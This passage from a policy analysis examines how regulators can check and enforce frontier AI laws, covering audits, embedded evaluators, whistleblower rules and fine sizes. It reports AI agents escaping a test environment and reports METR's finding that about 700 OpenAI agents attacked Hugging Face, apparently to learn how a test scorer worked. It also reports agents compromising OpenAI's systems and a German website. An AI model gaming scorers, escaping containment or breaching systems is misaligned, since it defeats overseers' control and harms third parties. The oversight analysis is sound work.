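The Commission's procedural rules allow closer monitoring. If a provider shares information in real time or close to it, the Commission can decide how the provider should do so through a direct software connection. The AI Office could, for example, learn from a feed of serious security alerts within hours that AI agents had escaped a test environment. The office would need staff to watch the feed at night and on weekends, and the developer's own systems would still have to detect the escape first.

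## How can a regulator check what a developer reports?

Most evidence about frontier AI comes from the developer. The developer trains the model, designs the tests, keeps the logs and employs nearly everyone who understands the results. In California, New York and Illinois, it also writes the framework that officials use to judge it. Ziosi describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. To check those claims, officials need information that the developer did not select.

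### Proving that a company broke a vague promise

To win a case against a company for violating its own framework, California's Attorney General has to show what the framework required and that the company failed to do it. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate testing before significant deployments". Another promises to give two outside teams 200 hours each to try to extract weapons instructions from every new model before release. Both then release a model after one afternoon of testing. The teams' time sheets would prove that the second developer broke its promise. The first developer will say that an afternoon was appropriate, and the state will need expert witnesses to argue that no reasonable developer would agree. The state may also have to prove that the deployment was "significant".

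A developer can also leave its more demanding promises out of the framework it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has criticized the framework as weaker than the voluntary policy and said it contains nothing binding on internal use of models. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy without violating the framework, and the state would have to rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

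Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because outsiders can see that a company has published no framework but need inside information to discover that it skipped half of its promised tests.

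### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check, in the form of yearly audits that begin in 2028. Each large developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related California bill, the auditor's report must include whether the developer substantially complied, any material departures from the law, the state of the developer's internal controls and any conflicts of interest. The developer must also publish a high-level summary.

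An auditor with these records could find out that a company skipped tests it had promised to run. But the audit checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework, so a company that promised little can pass. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of developers' safety and security practices themselves. A yearly audit may also come too late, since a company can release several models between audits.

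California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53, then took a less direct route in 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 provides the standards that auditors will apply. As the bill stood in July 2026, a new commission, due by July 2027, would write two kinds:

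- A minimum compliance standard, for judging whether an AI system meets state law.
- An advanced safety standard, for judging whether it goes substantially further. Auditors who can make this judgement may qualify as independent verification organizations.

The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, despite the CBS headline, and the July version of SB 813 created no liability just for failing to meet a standard. The laws mainly help build an auditing profession that later statutes could use. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce had argued, largely accurately, that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and no system for holding auditors to account. The Chamber also doubted that a seven-member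 commission could master uses of AI as different as medicine and transport, and the committee suggested adding staff or expert working groups.

Illinois may benefit from California's work. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and if California's commission starts on its deadline, it will have six months to write some standards before the Illinois requirement begins.

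Good standards may not help much if the developer can choose a lenient auditor. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

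The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 plants, assigned each of them an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the other plants' auditors to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

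The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than AI evaluations, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, while a second evaluator needs the same version of the model and the original test setup. The European Commission could use its testing powers to repeat evaluations, but Illinois officials have no similar power.

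*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when the same auditor had visited before. Some factories may have improved between visits, but the second finding is still a warning for AI, where so few people can do audits that the same auditors are likely to return every year.

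AI developers already pay some of their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An Accenture employee who reports a serious flaw would therefore be criticizing both a client and an important supplier. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said it was paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

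### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors work at a developer for weeks or months, with some of the access that employees have. They can watch a model during training and ask staff about decisions as they make them, which an auditor who arrives a year later can't do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but each company negotiates its own terms.

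Outside experts can notice weaknesses that an official who reads only the company's report would miss. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report arguing that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR, which also saw unpublished material, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. A developer that keeps relying on weak evidence may get its next conclusion wrong, even if its earlier ones were right.

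The terms of three recent arrangements differ considerably. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News cover the first. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published the terms of its own arrangement, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the third, a summer pilot.

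| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Announced October 2026 | Four months, announced November 2026 | July 21 to August 11, 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people | Two people |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Internal code and documentation |
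| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Some technical staff |
| Publication | No company approval needed | Two reports | A broad summary; the full 61-page report went only to OpenAI |
| Redaction | Limited categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Sensitive information; the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently |

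METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the three for a regulator. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), if Anthropic removes something, METR can describe the kind of information removed and object in public. But METR is the only evaluator at Anthropic's highest level of access. Some evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

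An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that nobody had read a monitoring alert for a week, Apollo would have to find the record or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but requests for confirmation also give the company advance notice of what assessors have learned.

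OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors could read its internal Slack messages. This matters because staff often discuss a problem on Slack long before anyone writes a formal document about it. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

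The other three assessors at OpenAI have narrower or less certain roles. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that it has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish findings, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

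Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because an assessor could take trade secrets to a competitor. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as details of how a company trained a model to hide its reasoning might be. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced its more generous terms for METR.

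Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may read, and the examiner, unlike METR, reports to an authority that can give the bank orders. Boero reports that METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff. This protects secrets but makes it harder to compare Anthropic with OpenAI. A regulator that received findings on both companies could compare them.

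These are private agreements that a company could end or decline to renew. A developer could make its commitment firmer by writing it into its frontier AI framework, because SB 53 would then require the developer to keep the commitment until it published a change.

### How scope shaped METR's findings

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an independent investigation depends on its terms, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days in June and July, and they answered seven agreed questions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms.

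| What a regulator would want to know | Could the investigators answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do during the attack? | Largely. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. |
| Why did they attack? | Partly. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. |
| Had similar things happened during training? | No. Earlier incidents from training were outside the scope. |
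| What happened when agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems? | No. This was also outside the scope. |
| Did OpenAI investigate properly, and will its planned fixes work? | No. The scope excluded both. |

METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish what OpenAI knew or whether its precautions were adequate, which are the main issues in California's lawsuit. The report doesn't mention earlier warnings, but there may have been some. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, weeks before the period OpenAI had chosen for the report to cover.

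Excluding the training incidents also limited what the investigators could learn about causes. METR has called for investigations into what motives lead agents to misbehave and how training produces those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case, METR could read the agents' reasoning during the attack but could not trace it back to earlier incidents in training.

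Time and data also mattered. OpenAI first invited the team for two days. After the investigators reported questions and gaps in their data, it invited them for two more visits, for a total of six days. At first they thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. If they had been given only the original two days, they might well have published the mistake.

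Even with six days, the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reported. OpenAI saw a private report that quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but it limited the published version to 30.

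METR did not accept payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding. But removing the fee, as in Gujarat, does not remove this pressure if the developer still decides whom to invite next time.

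OpenAI deserves some credit for giving METR access, which SB 53 did not require, and for supplying more data when METR asked. A regulator with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position, because it could extend the dates under review when it found an earlier warning, and the company couldn't switch to a different reviewer.

### Employees who speak up

A whistleblower can tell officials which dates to ask about. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

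However, the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who happens to see a dangerous test result probably doesn't qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. Contractors were dropped from the bill, although developers often use outside specialists to attack their models to find weaknesses. Embedded assessors aren't employees of the developer either, so they have to rely on their contracts for protection.

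Winshell's title is slightly overstated, because an older California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The product engineer could therefore report that the company had broken its framework. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that are legal, such as a frightening test result that the company's vague framework doesn't require it to act on. Such cases could be common, because SB 53 allows flexible frameworks.

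The EU has nearly the opposite arrangement. Since August 2, 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and those who help a whistleblower. But it covers only reports of breaches of the law, so it offers less to someone worried about a danger the Act permits. It also works through EU countries' national laws, and an employee in San Francisco probably couldn't use it against an American employer. That employee could still send information to the AI Office's secure channel, but with less protection.

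Whistleblowers can reveal what people inside a company knew, which test results alone rarely show, but they may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. A July 2025 amendment to the bill added a yearly public summary of whistleblower reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act requires the Attorney General to produce an anonymized summary each year from 2027. If a summary contains no reports, readers won't be able to tell whether companies behaved well or employees stayed quiet.

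### What California could do with internal-use summaries

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already receives some information that the public can't see. Large developers regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to the statutory text on the Cal OES website, these summaries must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from such use. They matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

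A single summary is hard to check because the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. Regulators can learn more by comparing several summaries. Suppose a developer reports in March that its monitoring would catch any agent that tried to disable security controls, then discloses in June that agents had been trying to do this since February. Officials could ask when the company found out and whether it had tested the monitoring before describing it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might then apply, though the developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

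Officials could also compare companies' reports. If four developers describe how they stop agents from copying model weights and a fifth doesn't mention the problem, officials should call the fifth. They could also use public assessments such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. California could compare METR's findings with the summaries the same companies filed for that period. If the two conflicted, the office could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can issue a subpoena.

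None of this requires new powers, but someone has to keep the summaries in a consistent form and compare them. The act doesn't prescribe a format, and a developer can choose an inconvenient schedule or write in generalities. Officials could publish a suggested template. Companies could ignore it, but a refusal to answer a question that every competitor answered would be informative.

### China's checks before release

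In China, the state checks many AI systems before the public can use them. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider submits its assessment and test material to a provincial office, which can run its own tests on the model before passing the application to the national regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

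A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets numerical requirements for part of the assessment. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. An official can easily tell that a model scoring 85% has failed, whereas a requirement for "appropriate testing" leaves room for argument. The provider also has a strong reason to supply missing information quickly, because it needs clearance before launch.

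However, the system has a different purpose from the frontier AI laws. Many of its questions concern political content, along with discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. A chatbot could refuse every question about a banned political subject and still be good at breaking into computer networks. Companies can also train a model to pass if the questions are predictable. A government with the power to block dangerous chatbots can also use it to block chatbots that criticize the government.

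Western regulators could require tests for weapons assistance and hacking before release, copying the timing of the Chinese checks but not their political content. They would need more technical staff, and a delay at the regulator would hold up every launch. Such a system would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The Chinese measures don't require companies to file generative AI models that they develop or use without offering them to the public.

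## Are the penalties large enough to matter?

A regulator that can prove a violation also needs a penalty large enough to deter it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) models breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. A company that weighs only money complies when the gain from a violation is smaller than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

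Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion can gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model early. It thinks there is a 25% chance that a regulator will catch it and fine it. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $0.25 million, so the company still expects to gain $99.75 million by skipping the test. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, would be $600 million, with an expected cost of $150 million, so the company would run the test. The break-even fine is $400 million, because a quarter of that equals the gain.

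More inspectors wouldn't make the $1 million fine a deterrent in this example, because even if California caught every violation, the company would pay $1 million for a gain of $100 million. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million is a deterrent as long as the chance of paying it is above about 17%, but delay can weaken it. If the company pays after five years of litigation and earns 10% a year on the money until then, the fine costs it only about $373 million in today's money, which is below break-even. A regulator can prevent this by charging interest.

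Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. The company made an operating loss that quarter, but $1 million is still trivial next to the value of an earlier release.

The EU's ceiling rises with a company's turnover. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* takes this to mean the whole group's worldwide turnover, so Google's ceiling would reflect its advertising income too. Turnover comes from the preceding financial year, which matters a great deal for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would give a ceiling of about $170 million, while a full year at the 2026 rate would give about $2 billion. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as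 it does in EU competition law, the Commission could impose a much larger fine by deciding a year later.

Becker's own rule bases the fine on the harm a violation does, regardless of what the company gains. If the state caught every offender, the right fine would equal the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. Suppose a skipped test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion, roughly the smallest that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The expected harm is $1 million, which is SB 53's maximum fine. If the company had a 25% chance of having to pay, the fine would have to be $4 million. For a $200 billion disaster with the same probabilities, the fine would have to be $800 million.

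Under this rule, a company whose gain exceeds the harm may break the law and pay the fine. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) objected to counting an offender's gain as a benefit to society, and asked for evidence that society valued the gains from murder or arson. An early release is different because customers may benefit from it. But the developer would get most of the gain while strangers bore most of the risk, which is a good reason to set fines high enough to prevent the violation.

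### What counts as one violation?

All three state laws set their maximum penalties per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Documents, statements and incidents are fairly easy to count, but a failure to comply with a framework could be one violation, or one for each model, each skipped test or each day. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't specify which, though it ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

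Suppose a developer skips a promised test on three models and takes 100 days to correct this. The maximum penalties would be as follows.

| Unit of counting | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failure | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | $100 million | $298 million |

Even $298 million is less than the $400 million needed to deter a single $100 million shortcut in the earlier example.

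The New York and Illinois figures assume that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent" and carries a maximum penalty of $3 million. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) doesn't specify whether a court must have ruled on the first violation before a second one can be subsequent. If it must, the penalties for three models would total at most $3 million. Counting violations by the day also looks unlikely in New York. The state charges developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file a disclosure statement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A developer could argue that legislators would have written a daily penalty for other violations if they had wanted one. SB 53 has no daily penalty to support that argument, and courts must interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

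California has won a very large sum from small penalties because a court counted so many violations. In 2016 the state sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon for misrepresenting the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law each allowed at most $2,500 per violation. The trial court counted written and spoken marketing communications and found 153,351 violations of the first law and 121,844 of the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Seeks SCOTUS Review of $302 Million Fine in Pelvic Mesh Case* (2022). It imposed $1,250 for each violation, for a total of nearly $344 million.

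The appeals court accepted most of this but removed the penalties for thousands of conversations because the state hadn't proved what the sales representatives said in them (Counsel Stack's *People v. Johnson & Johnson*). That left $302 million. The companies argued that they'd had no fair warning that the total could be that large, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law's *J&J $302 Million Pelvic Mesh Fine a Skip for Supreme Court* (2023)).

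The Unfair Competition Law is also one of the laws California is using against OpenAI. If a judge counted only 80 losses of control as violations, at $2,500 for each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If the judge counted every misleading message to a customer, the maximum could be hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that breaks SB 53 by skipping tests would be in a better position than Johnson & Johnson, because it would have few models and few tests to count, but a developer that repeated a false safety claim in many documents might not be.

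The EU mostly avoids this problem because the European Commission considers how long a violation lasted. A 100-day violation should therefore bring a larger penalty than a one-day violation, though the same maximum applies to both.

### What the formula leaves out

A company that gets caught can lose much more than the fine. Customers may cancel contracts, researchers may resign, and investors may demand better terms. In the invented example, a $1 million fine would be enough if these other losses came to $399 million. Losses that large are plausible for a developer whose customers include banks and hospitals, but those customers would have to hear about the violation and care about it.

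Repetition makes such losses more likely. Stigler pointed out that if the chance of detection is *p* for one offence, the chance of at least one detection in *n* offences is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company with a 25% chance of being caught each time it skipped a test would have about a 68% chance of being caught at least once if it skipped four. A single exposure could drive customers away, even if the other skipped tests were never discovered.

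Lawsuits by injured people could cost developers even more. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, but Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warn developers in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that general laws, including the one on false advertising, may still apply to the frameworks they publish. A finding that a company broke its own framework could also help a victim show that the company was careless. Yet a disaster might cost more than the developer is worth. Bankruptcy limits what the owners can lose, so fines and damages give them no reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.

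Becker's model also assumes that someone adds up these costs for the whole company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may instead compare the bonus with the small chance of personal embarrassment, and treat the fine as the legal department's responsibility.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

Workplace inspections can reduce injuries even at small companies that don't face fines of hundreds of millions. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected companies with 409 others that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Each comparison company was in the same industry and region as an inspected company and as close as possible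 to it in size.

Random selection matters because many inspections follow a recent accident or a safety complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections. The researchers also used claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because companies often record more of their injuries in their own logs after an inspection.

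Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or company survival, though the estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of several percent. Levine (2012) told Congress that the reduction in injuries seemed to last at least five years.

He also estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, though the figure depends on an insurer's rough estimate of indirect costs such as lost production. If it is even approximately right, many companies had been overlooking safety improvements that would have paid for themselves. Becker's model assumes that companies weigh costs too carefully to do that. Levine suggests that an inspection may work partly by giving managers information or drawing their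 attention to safety.

For frontier AI, this is encouraging evidence that visits change conduct, but it is little help in deciding how large a fine should be. The study didn't separate the effect of a fine from the effect of a visit, and it didn't measure whether the threat of inspection changed conduct at companies that inspectors never visited. The companies had about 34 employees on average and hazards that inspectors understood. An AI developer employs many of the world's experts on its own models, so it may learn less from an inspector than a small factory does.

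### A pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only when a company refuses to cooperate. They drew the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators should use it most. The next levels are warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, finally, loss of the licence. Regulators move back down when the company starts cooperating. Persuasion depends on the penalties above it, because a company has more reason to listen to a request if it knows what could follow.

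The frontier laws have these steps:

| Step | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Informal contact; in Illinois, an auditor's yearly recommendations from 2028 | Technical compliance dialogues |
| Demand for information | Required reports and filings | Requests for documents; access to the model |
| Financial penalty | Up to $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York and Illinois | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
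| Order to correct a violation | None | Corrective or risk-mitigation measures |
| Removal from the market | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The EU has a nearly complete enforcement pyramid, a range of measures that escalates from persuasion to severe sanctions. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office intends to start with the mildest measures and escalate from there. The states have only one measure beyond persuasion, and it is a low penalty. Under SB 53, a developer that pays $1 million and still refuses to run a promised test risks only another $1 million.

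New York's original RAISE Act, whose text appears in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The amended penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes only civil penalties. California's SB 53 allows injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, for example by stopping a developer from firing an employee who reported a dangerous test. A judge could not use the act to stop the test itself.

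Escalation takes time, and a regulator that always starts with a conversation lets every company break the law once with little consequence. That is acceptable when a framework is missing a section. But if a model is already helping people make weapons, officials need to skip the milder steps, and only the EU's law lets them order the model off the market.

### Would another sanction work better than a fine?

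Making a company surrender its profits, as California has asked for in its case against OpenAI, can add to a fine that is too small. But it can't by itself deter a company that expects to go unpunished most of the time. The developer in the example would lose its $100 million gain in one case out of four and keep it in the other three, so it would still expect to be $75 million ahead. The state would also have to work out how much of a model's profit came from skipping one test.

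A court order can stop a dangerous practice that a rich company would otherwise continue and pay fines for. But it does little to deter the first violation, because the company keeps whatever it gained before the order.

Withdrawing a model from the market can cost a developer far more than a fine. If one model earns $5 billion of the developer's $20 billion annual turnover, each month off the market costs about $417 million in sales. Withdrawal also removes the advantage of hurrying, since a developer that launches a model a month early and then has to withdraw it for two months has lost time. But hospitals, schools and businesses that rely on the model would suffer too, so officials will hesitate to use this sanction unless the danger is serious. Withdrawal also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and it has no effect on a model that the developer uses only internally.

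Personal liability targets the manager who earns the bonus, but the penalties in the three state laws and the EU's fines for general-purpose models fall on companies. Florida sued five OpenAI entities over ChatGPT under older laws on June 1, 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman personally as a defendant. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits and a court order, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

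A chief executive has more to fear from a personal judgment than from a fine that shareholders pay. This deterrent weakens if the company or an insurer covers the cost. Personal liability could also be unfair, because large companies divide decisions among many people, and the person who signed the safety report may have had the least power to delay the launch. It fits best where a particular person made a decision and left a record of it, as when an executive approved a statement knowing it was false.

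### When a larger fine deters less

Raising a fine can weaken deterrence, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Becker noted this problem when he considered how a state could reach a given expected penalty most cheaply. Detection costs money and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, so a tiny chance of an enormous fine seems best. Eighteenth-century English courts could impose the death penalty for many lesser crimes, but it was seldom carried out. Suppose the EU doubled its maximum, so that the invented developer risked $1.2 billion. If courts then demanded more proof and the chance of paying fell from 25% to 8%, the expected penalty would fall from $150 million to $96 million, and the company would skip the test.

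Mistaken penalties also reduce deterrence, as Stigler observed, because a company has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. Suppose the rules are so unclear that the developer has a 25% chance of a $600 million fine if it skips the test and a 10% chance if it runs the test. Compliance then lowers its expected fine by only $90 million, less than the $100 million it gains by skipping. With clearer rules, the same fine could be enough to deter the developer from skipping the test.

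Large fines also give developers more reason to hide problems. A developer facing a $1 million penalty has little reason to hide a bad test result from the regulator, but one facing $600 million might avoid running the test or putting the result in writing. Regulators can counter this by penalizing concealment itself, as the EU does. In the late 1980s, the federal workplace safety agency imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine. The most likely explanation is that other plants saw the fines and started counting injuries properly, since the plants hadn't suddenly become twice as dangerous. SB 53's penalty for failing to report an incident is far too small to have the same effect on a large developer.

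The threat of a huge fine may make companies too cautious. They might hold back a useful medical model because of a minor legal doubt, or spend money on tests that look good in court but reveal little. Under SB 53, developers write the promises that the state enforces, so if breaking a promise cost $600 million, a sensible lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Higher fines would therefore work better alongside minimum requirements that a developer can't remove from its framework.

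Finally, a regulator may be afraid to use its largest penalty. For the Commission, fining an American developer $600 million could bring years of litigation and a dispute with Washington. A smaller fine that it is willing to impose can deter just as much. A $200 million fine with a 75% chance of payment has the same expected cost as a $600 million fine with a 25% chance, and the company is more likely to pay the smaller fine while the people who skipped the test still work there.

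## Does it help or hurt that only a few companies are regulated?

About a dozen companies train the most capable AI models, which makes some of a regulator's work easier. Officials can name nearly every company they need to watch, assign specialists to each one for years, and demand expensive precautions that the companies can pay for. But these companies also employ most of the people who understand the technology. They can afford lobbyists and long lawsuits, and a government may need their taxes and investment too much to punish them. Large banks and aircraft makers have had similar relationships with their regulators for decades, and investigators have examined major failures in both industries.

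### What counts as capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it supervises. The best-known account, Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, argues that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry often prefers protection from new rivals to a subsidy, because newcomers would demand a share of the subsidy. For example, by 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

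Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. The limits tended to be stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed best. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

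A small industry should find it easier to organize this kind of influence. Ten companies may each gain or lose a lot of money from a rule, while millions of citizens have little reason to follow the hearings. By this reasoning, frontier AI companies should be able to capture their regulators easily.

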